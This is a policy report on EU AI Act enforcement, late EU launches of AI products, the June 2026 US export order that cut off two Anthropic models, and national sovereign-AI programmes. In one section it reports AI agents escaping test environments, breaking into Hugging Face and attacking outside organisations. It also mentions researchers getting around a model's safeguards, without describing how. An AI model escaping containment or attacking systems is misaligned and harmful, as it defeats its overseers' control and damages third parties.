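This might bring results faster than a long court case, but it also lets a company delay by negotiating. For comparison, the Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023, four months after the relevant duties began to apply. It took two more years to fine X €120 million.

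The AI Office is also small. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for another 38 people in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that, given its size, the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

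American pressure is a further difficulty. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would probably bring a similar response.

### Products that came late to Europe

Two laws older than the AI Act account for most of the delays with a known legal cause. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what companies may do with personal data, including training models on it. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law, requires the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers", to open some of their features to rivals.

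| Product | First public release | EU release | Gap | Law cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, now Gemini | March 2023 | July 2023 | Nearly 4 months | GDPR |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | None |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | Nearly 18 months | GDPR |
| Google's AI Overviews in search | May 2024 | March 2025 | Over 10 months | None |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice for subscribers | September 2024 | October 2024 | 4 weeks | None named |
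| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | DMA |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 12 weeks | None named |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 5 February 2025 | 3 days | None named |
| Live Translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | DMA |

Ireland's data protection regulator supervised Google over Bard and Meta over Meta AI because both companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. In June 2023 it said Google had not given it enough information about Bard, and Google postponed the EU launch. In June 2024 it asked Meta to pause plans to train on Europeans' public posts, and Meta held back its assistant in response. When Meta AI later launched in the EU, it offered only text chat, and Meta had not trained the model on data from EU users.

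Meta went further with Llama 3.2. In September 2024, it released the image-reading versions under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU. The company blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. According to reports at the time, its main concern was training on European data under the GDPR, not the AI Act.

Apple's case is the clearest example of a law causing a delay. In October 2024, people in the EU could use Apple Intelligence in English on their Macs but not on their iPhones. The GDPR and the AI Act applied equally to both devices, but the DMA covered the iPhone's operating system and not the Mac's. Apple had said it feared the DMA would force it to open the new features to rivals in ways that weakened privacy and security.

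### Does the AI Act delay releases?

No company in the table cited the AI Act as the main reason for a delay. The table is limited evidence of the Act's effect on releases, because all but one of the products came out before August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Companies might still have held products back in anticipation of the Act, and its ban on AI that reads people's emotions at work or school had applied since February 2025. Some observers suspected that this ban had made OpenAI cautious about Advanced Voice, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

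Releases since the Act's model duties began to apply on 2 August 2025 are a better test of its effect on timing. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in Europe on 7 August, the same day as elsewhere, and Google did the same with Gemini 3 that November. These launches show that developers can meet the duties, or are willing to risk falling short, without delaying their European releases, though two launches don't prove that the Act imposes no burden.

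Neither Britain nor Switzerland has to apply the AI Act or the DMA, yet Sora reached both countries on the same day as the EU, so the AI Act alone can hardly explain the delay. Bard and Claude launched in Britain months before the EU, although Britain had kept nearly the same data protection law after Brexit. This may have been because regulators applied the law differently, or because it was convenient to start with English speakers.

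Some of the delays have commercial explanations. OpenAI suspended new sign-ups for Sora on its first day in the United States because demand exceeded its capacity, and opening it to 450 million Europeans would have added to that demand. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in the same update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish worldwide. The lack of these languages made an earlier European launch less valuable to Apple, but it cannot fully explain the delay, because Mac users in the EU already had the English version.

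Companies can also use a delay to bargain. In September 2025 Apple listed the features missing in Europe and called for the repeal of the Digital Markets Act. Its threat to withhold more features may be sincere, but it is also meant to persuade voters who own iPhones. A company that is short of chips or translators also has little reason to admit it if it can blame EU regulation.

The measured delays also depend on the starting date. Meta AI's delay is 18 months if counted from its limited American test, but 11 months if counted from its wider international release in April 2024. A list of late products leaves out those that arrived on time and those that companies never built because of the rules. The products never built would be the most serious harm if there are many of them.

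A delay can also benefit users. Before Bard launched in the EU, Google gave people more information about how it used their data and more control over it. Four months was a fairly short wait for those changes, although a business that needed the tool might disagree.

### The Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic

The first real challenge for the Act concerned how developers handle models during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the AI agent behind the Hugging Face break-in ran on two OpenAI models and had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act.

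The Commission used its new powers for the first time in the last week of August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. Many of these companies had published only brief summaries of their training data, or none.

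Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies that received the security questions. In October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that both had already handed over documents voluntarily but that the AI Office considered these insufficient. Virkkunen said the questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

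Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission's more cautious reply that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU.

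### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market. Lawyers doubted in October that the Commission could act against either company, because both incidents happened during tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

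If a model was already on sale in the EU, the exemption should not protect its developer merely because the accident happened during a later test. The developer of an unreleased model has a stronger case, but the same paragraph of the Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Commission could argue that a test in which a model breaks into a real company's servers fits that description. The developer could answer that it had planned a contained test, and that the Act uses the phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory.

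The Act's preamble also gives the Commission some support, since it says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But a preamble helps courts interpret a law and cannot create a duty that the articles exclude.

The Commission can avoid most of this argument by examining whether the incidents reveal weaknesses in each company's overall security. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in Europe, and the Act requires them to protect those models and manage their risks. The Commission's questions were broad enough to cover company-wide security. This approach would be legally safer than treating the escape itself as an offence, though the companies could object that incidents in a test environment prove little about the systems their customers use.

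Virkkunen said on 9 October that the Act was adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If the lawyers are right about the exemption, that was too optimistic, because developers test their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release, and the EU would have little authority over them during that time. If the Commission is right, it would supervise research done largely in California, and the American government would probably resist that.

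### Von der Leyen's call to pace frontier models

Von der Leyen went beyond the Act in her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, saying that Europe should "pace the frontier", meaning that it should help slow or limit the development of the most powerful models so that safety measures can keep up. She was particularly worried about hacking and about models that improve themselves, and she cited chief executives who had told the Commission it was time to slow down.

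Von der Leyen's proposal was modest. According to the European Commission's summary of her speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), she promised to bring the main frontier labs together to discuss how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts", which would still leave the companies to set the pace. She also wants to work with Canada, Britain and others on testing models and on early warnings of danger.

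She said in the same speech that Europe could benefit most from AI without developing the frontier models itself. The year before, she had called European AI essential to the continent's independence. The new position is more realistic, given how far behind Mistral is, but it leaves the EU trying to slow down companies whose products it also wants its factories and hospitals to use.

Reactions were mixed. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied the language of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, almost word for word. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how any slowdown treats its competitors, though agreeing with a lab does not make the policy wrong. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided, and that sceptics pointed out most leading developers are outside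 Europe.

The Commission can put pressure on developers by keeping a model out of the EU, a large and wealthy market that developers in need of revenue would not want to lose. But this power only affects whether the model is available in the EU. An American lab could keep training the model, use it internally and sell it elsewhere, while European companies went without it. The threat is therefore most credible as a way to make a developer fix a specific fault, such as poor security, and much less credible as a way to slow AI development in general.

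The EU also needs people who can judge whether a model is safe. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the European think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that Europe needs deep technical knowledge of models and hardware but does not need to win the race to build the largest models. Access is also a problem, since even ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 late.

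Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the speech's directness but found no clear red lines in it. He also wanted to know what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system was still under human control. The Act would allow the Commission to order such a model off the European market, but von der Leyen did not say when she would do so.

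## The American order that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter telling it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Fable 5 stayed off for nearly three weeks. The US government thus went further than the European Commission, which can order a developer to take a model off the European market but has not yet done so.

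### The two aims of American policy

The US government wants other countries to use American AI, but it also wants to keep the most dangerous parts of that technology away from its adversaries. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed offering allies the full range of American chips, models, software and applications so that they would not buy from China. An executive order issued at the same time told the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export these products as packages. A Commerce Department programme of this kind supported OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Chile.

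The government pursues the second aim mainly through export controls. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It sorted countries into three groups, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Eighteen close allies got preferential access to American chips, countries under an arms embargo got almost none, and all others faced a cap on the computing power they could import. According to the summary in the Federal Register, the rule also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. This control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

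Allies in the middle group objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would drop the diffusion rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". The law firm Pillsbury points out that the department had only issued a press release about a planned rescission, though many accounts treat the announcement as the end of the rule. Officials stopped enforcing the rule but left it in the regulations for another 18 months.

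They also promised a replacement that would make it simpler to deploy American AI securely abroad. The department sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Three months later, when officials became worried about Fable 5, they had no general rule on foreign access to AI models that they were willing to apply.

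William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, describes an old dilemma in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. Loose controls let adversaries obtain technology with military uses, but strict controls deprive American companies of the revenue they need to develop the next product and encourage foreign buyers to find or build alternatives. This has already happened with night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. Reinsch sees no level of control that avoids both problems, and thinks the United States would do better to concentrate on innovating faster.

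### From the release to the return of access

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was the version for the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed some risky requests, such as those about cybersecurity or biology, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

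Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, three days after the release. In it, he threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models that night but kept its older ones running, so customers could still use Opus 4.8. On Monday its engineers met officials at the Commerce Department, and the two sides then talked daily.

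On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. Fable 5, the safer version of the model, therefore stayed unavailable to everyone for a few days after selected organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

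On 30 June, the government lifted its controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day on the company's own services, and as soon as possible on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### Why a rule about nationality became a worldwide outage

Lutnick required a licence to supply the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. In American export law, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. Blocking internet connections from abroad would therefore not have been enough, because the rule also applied to foreign persons inside the country, such as a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle.

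Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, since an email address and a payment card do not establish it. Checking people who used the models through business customers would have been harder still, because one company's software may send requests on behalf of thousands of employees and clients whom Anthropic has no contact with. Anthropic could perhaps have built an identity check with months to prepare, but the order took effect immediately, so it had one evening and risked prosecution if it gave access to people the order barred.

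The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this might have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted those employees and the foreign employees of the trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction. A French engineer at an approved American company could then use the model, but French companies still had no access.

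The outage might have lasted longer if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationalities. American customers would have kept their access, and the government would have faced less pressure at home to settle the dispute. A foreign government that relies on an American model should therefore be wary of identity checks, which would let a developer serve trusted foreigners under a licence but would also make it practical to cut off foreigners alone.

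### The "is informed" letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, normally publishes lists of the products and technologies that need an export licence. When it has to act quickly against a particular risk, it can instead send one company a private letter saying it now needs a licence for a specified transaction. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because the duty begins when BIS informs the company. BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments first.

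Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has fairly regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, and that public restrictions often follow. The Anthropic letter was the same kind of letter, but it applied to every foreigner.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

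The regulation on military intelligence fits the order badly, since it covers a short list of countries and Lutnick's restriction applied to every foreign country. The government could correctly argue that a ban on the listed countries alone would be easy to evade, because a Chinese or Russian spy might use a French account, but the same reasoning would justify a worldwide licence for almost any online service with a possible military use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) grants that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls the worldwide scope unprecedented.

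The section on emerging technologies has a procedural difficulty, which two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress raised in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they understood the Act to require before it identifies an emerging technology. They also asked who had tested the models, whether rival models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. Other developers need these answers to know whether their next releases could face a similar restriction.

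### Is answering a foreigner's prompt an export?

When someone in Lyon uses Fable 5, their question goes to a server that runs the model and sends back an answer, but not a copy of the model. Whether the order is legal depends largely on whether Anthropic has exported anything in this exchange. Rozenshtein considers whether export controls could apply to the model's weights, its answers or access to it.

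Export controls apply most clearly to a model's weights, because sending them abroad is much like sending a blueprint. American law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so a control on weights would affect the company's foreign employees and hardly anyone else.

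Some of a model's answers might count as exports. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, and the regulations already cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a model gave a foreigner working instructions for such software, the answer might need a licence. Most answers contain no such instructions, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. To defend the order on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about this.

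**Access** was the government's broadest theory, and it contradicts the department's past advice. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown found these opinions still on the bureau's website in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under a 2016 BIS rule, potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works.

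The government's best reply may be distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. With enough access, the rival can copy some of what makes the model valuable, and Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese labs doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The essay argues that access to a model likewise should not count as a release of technology just because distillation is possible. The comparison is legally persuasive, though copying a model by distillation may be more practical than copying a program by reconstructing its source code.

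In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled technology. Legislators presumably thought BIS did not yet have that authority, although they sometimes pass laws simply to remove doubt.

Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, considered the legal basis at least plausible. Lawyers who wrote after reading it were more sceptical. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later. That removed most of the company's grievance and gave the courts less reason to settle the question, so the department can try the same legal theory again.

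### The security concern and Anthropic's objections

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government learned of their report and asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. David Sacks, who had left the White House by then, said the company refused because it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". He said the weakness was serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable and called the export control a last resort.

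There is a reasonable case for acting fast. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, and Anthropic had made it widely available. If the safeguards had failed badly, attackers could have caused irreversible damage, whereas a government that withdraws a model by mistake can restore it a few weeks later.

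Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed that the safeguards had failed badly. According to the company, the technique worked only in a narrow set of cases and uncovered minor flaws that were already known. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a general way to defeat them. Anthropic believes no developer can make a model completely resistant to such techniques, and that recalling models over every narrow weakness would therefore stop the whole industry from releasing any.

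Over the next two weeks Anthropic tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones could identify them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. This is the most important evidence on Anthropic's side, because withdrawing one model protects nobody if an attacker can get the same help from another. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, for much the same reason.

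Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also refuses more harmless programming requests than before. The weakness was therefore real, although Anthropic's evidence suggests it was too small to justify a worldwide recall. Outsiders can't judge the government's evidence because Lutnick gave no specific reasons in his letter.

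Some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it sought to rule out their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the company is challenging in court. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes a cybersecurity researcher, Peter Girnus, who took the opposite view. He thought that if you "describe your product as a munition", you should expect a government to believe you.

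The government's treatment of OpenAI makes punishment a less convincing explanation on its own. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first, and OpenAI agreed. Anthropic, however, received an order with penalties attached rather than a request, possibly because of its bad relationship with the government or because it had already turned down a request.

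Anthropic objected that the order came without a transparent process set out in law. The company was not against the government having the power to block a release, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power in an essay that month, along with independent risk assessments and protection against political favouritism.

### How other countries reacted

Companies that had built the models into their daily work had to stop mid-task, usually with no right to compensation. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss also weakened the cyber defences of American allies. The disruption was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. A model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would have been much harder to replace overnight.

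The European Commission responded within two days that American controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the episode also showed the need for technological sovereignty, the aim of the package of laws the Commission had just proposed. In France, politicians from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left drew the same conclusion. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

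G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days later. On 17 June von der Leyen told a session attended by Amodei that Europe and the United States "need to be strong partners in AI". She argued that both sides would benefit if Europeans could safely use the best models, because the two economies share technology and their financial systems are connected. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* also reports that EU officials planned to meet Anthropic in San Francisco the next day.

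Von der Leyen's conciliatory tone made sense because Europe wanted the models back and had little leverage. There is no sign that her appeal, or any other from Europe, shortened the outage. Anthropic and the Commerce Department resolved it between themselves with an agreement on safeguards and testing in the United States.

Austria proposed a more unusual remedy, urging the EU to explore hosting Anthropic. *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the proposal on 30 June, the day the controls ended. If hosting meant European data centres, it would not have helped, because Lutnick's order applied to Anthropic and to users anywhere in the world.

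To escape American orders, Anthropic would have to move its ownership, management and models out of the United States. Shipping the weights to Europe would clearly be an export, so the US government would have a much better legal case for stopping the move than it had for cutting off foreign users. Most of Anthropic's staff, investors and suppliers would also have to accept the move. The company had just filed confidentially for a stock-market listing and was trying to improve its relationship with Washington, so it had little reason to consider leaving.

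### Anthropic's own limits on Mythos 5

Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to a small group of chosen users before the government intervened, so European organisations outside that group would have had no access even without Lutnick's letter.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Whose decision it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners | Anthropic's |
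| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | The government's, and Anthropic's on how to comply |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 American companies and agencies | The government's |
| From 1 July | The general public | The approved American organisations first, then others | Anthropic's, in coordination with the government for Mythos 5 |

A staged release is a sensible precaution for a model like this because it lets defenders find and repair flaws in their software before attackers have the same tool. But somebody has to choose the defenders, and an American company will probably know the security teams of American cloud providers better than those of a Portuguese electricity company. The organisations left out are at greater risk, because they run much of the same software and have less help in repairing it.

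ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is the best-documented case. The EU was already negotiating for the agency's access before the order of 12 June. ENISA got access in September, three months after the selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The export controls were in force for only 18 days of those three months.

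The rest of the delay is harder to attribute. When the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the US government on extending Mythos 5 to other partners in the US and abroad. The government may have kept some influence over who came next without a formal order, or the negotiations with the EU may have been slow. Britain was better placed because its AI Security Institute already worked with Anthropic and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British customers still lost access in June.

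### Was this a chokepoint?

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published a theory that helps explain how one letter could affect so many countries. Global networks often depend on a few central hubs, such as the system banks use to exchange payment messages. A state with power over a hub can cut others off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also monitor what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect.

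Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of models and the clouds that serve them, nearly all under the jurisdiction of one or two governments. They describe the June order as "a chokepoint being closed" and say the search for alternative suppliers that followed is what the theory predicts.

They compare it with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems because they did not want to depend on American goodwill. An alternative to American AI would be harder to maintain, because a navigation satellite works for many years, while an AI model may be outdated within a year.

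American controls on encryption in the 1990s are a less encouraging precedent for Washington. They failed because people could copy and publish encryption software anywhere. A closed AI model is easier to control because customers never hold a copy. Open-weight models are more like encryption software, and they are the obvious fallback for a foreign government that fears another order.

Monitoring is also possible, although nothing in the June dispute shows that it happened. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. It has promised to tell US officials about significant patterns of misuse and to send them its threat reports before publication. It has not promised to hand over customers' conversations, but a foreign ministry should find out what these reports might reveal about the ministry's use before signing a contract.

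Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, objects to many European politicians' description of the order as a "kill switch" against Europe. Americans lost the models as well, and the government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily for all users, which would make no sense if it wanted to keep them for Americans.

Christakis thinks the order singled out foreigners because the government used export controls, which regulate what foreigners receive and give no clear power over an American who uses an American product at home. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly for making companies produce things, and no American agency can recall AI software the way the drug regulator can recall a medicine. Export control was therefore the quickest tool available.

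This account is convincing for the first two weeks but less convincing for the period after 26 June, when the government restored Mythos 5 to American organisations and left allied ones waiting. The government may have had practical reasons, since officials knew the American organisations and wanted to protect American infrastructure quickly. It still used its control to put Americans first, whatever it had intended on 12 June.

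Christakis himself criticises the order, arguing that nationality is a poor guide to danger because the order excluded a French expert defending a power grid but not an American criminal. He also objects to the secrecy, the lack of notice to allies, and the 90 minutes Anthropic reportedly had to respond before the order. But he points out that Europe has long argued that governments should be able to restrict a dangerous model. He also rejects the suggestion that Europe would be better off without American models, because losing them would leave its hospitals and banks with weaker defences.

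The chokepoint theory and Christakis's objection are compatible, because the first explains why the US government was able to interrupt access everywhere and the second explains why it probably wasn't trying to coerce Europe. For a ministry deciding how much to rely on an American model, intent matters mainly as a guide to how often this might happen, since a government that would never deliberately harm its allies can still cut them off while dealing with a security scare at home.

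### The rules on foreign access in December 2026

The licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended on 30 June, so ordinary foreign customers can use Fable 5 without the US government's permission. Anthropic still chooses who gets Mythos 5. The Commerce Department can still send "is informed" letters, and the 2018 Act that the June order was based on remains in force.

On 19 November 2026 the department formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including its category for model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the same regulation introduced controls on remote access to advanced chips. Anyone who supplies such chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau, or in China or another country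 under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units on a scale that BIS uses to measure chip performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were introduced in 2022. The operator of a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Narvik therefore has to know which customers belong to Chinese groups. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that chips sold there will end up in China. Some American companies operating in those countries are exempt.

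The regulation covers renting chips and does not require a licence for foreigners to ask an American model questions. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security still promises to pursue both aims of American policy, promoting American technology worldwide and keeping sensitive technology from being used against the United States.

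The most important arrangements for the models themselves are voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026, issued ten days before Lutnick's letter, created a process for developers to cooperate with the government before releasing frontier models. After the dispute, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to assign engineers and computing power to help test it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

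Early testing should make another sudden recall less likely, because officials can raise their concerns before customers depend on a model. It could also delay releases abroad or shorten the list of foreign customers, and people outside the talks would not know whether the developer or the government was responsible.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of weaknesses in model safeguards. Under the current proposal, the score depends on how much a weakness adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. The June weakness would score low on the first two criteria if Anthropic's description of it is accurate.

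A published scale would give foreign customers some idea of what might trigger another withdrawal. But the companies would write the standard for recalling their own products, and the US government has not committed to following it. Anthropic says these rules should eventually become law and apply equally to all frontier developers. Its published commitments give the US government early access and rapid warnings but include no notice period for customers abroad.

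## How much control a country can get: evidence across national programmes

The foreign governments in the cases so far are unusually rich, large or close to the US government, and none of them could stop the American order of June 2026 from cutting off their users. The widest count of what other governments are doing is the Sovereign AI Index from CNAS, a Washington think tank. According to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026), the index covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions when it came out in April 2026. By August it covered 184 projects in 67 countries and the EU.

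### What the index counts

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes a project only if it has a documented government commitment backed by money or other resources, an explicit national purpose, and a substantial investment in computing, models or data. The minimum investment is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data, which is low enough to include poorer countries. Where the budget is secret, the researchers judge a project's size from its hardware or model. The index excludes the United States, China and anything before December 2022. It also excludes contracts that mainly buy a finished AI service, so it gives little information about how widely a country uses AI.

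| | April 2026 version | Data to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 139 | 184 |
| Projects with a disclosed foreign partner | About 69% | About 63% |
| Share of those with an American partner | Four-fifths | Four-fifths |
| Infrastructure projects using Nvidia chips | 52% | 45% |
| UAE and Japan's share of disclosed investment | Over two-thirds | Nearly two-thirds |

About half of all projects (four-fifths of 63 per cent) seem to involve an American company, judging by the newer figures in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*.

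Foreign involvement has fallen slightly, but this may not mean that countries are becoming more independent. CNAS counts any company whose technology is critical to a project as a partner, including a chip supplier with no formal role, but the index entries do not always follow this rule. SK Telecom trained the South Korean model A.X K1 on Nvidia chips, yet the index lists only Korean partners. The entry for a planned Spanish supercomputer for health research lists no chip supplier, perhaps because nobody has chosen one. Roughly half of the projects added since January disclose no foreign partner, and some may name one later.

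The index also counts both chip suppliers and cloud operators as foreign partners, although governments depend on them in very different ways. The 63 per cent figure therefore measures how often governments need foreign technology, but not how many could suddenly lose a service.

The investment totals are less reliable than the project counts, because they combine money already spent with money governments have only announced. The index lists a $3.54 billion budget for a government cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. At 2.2 kilowatts per chip and $40 billion per gigawatt, 4,000 chips would cost about $350 million, so the budget probably covers much more than the computing. Even allowing for such errors, spending is very uneven. The ten largest spenders account for about 90 per cent of the disclosed total, and most other countries have disclosed no more than a few hundred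 million dollars.

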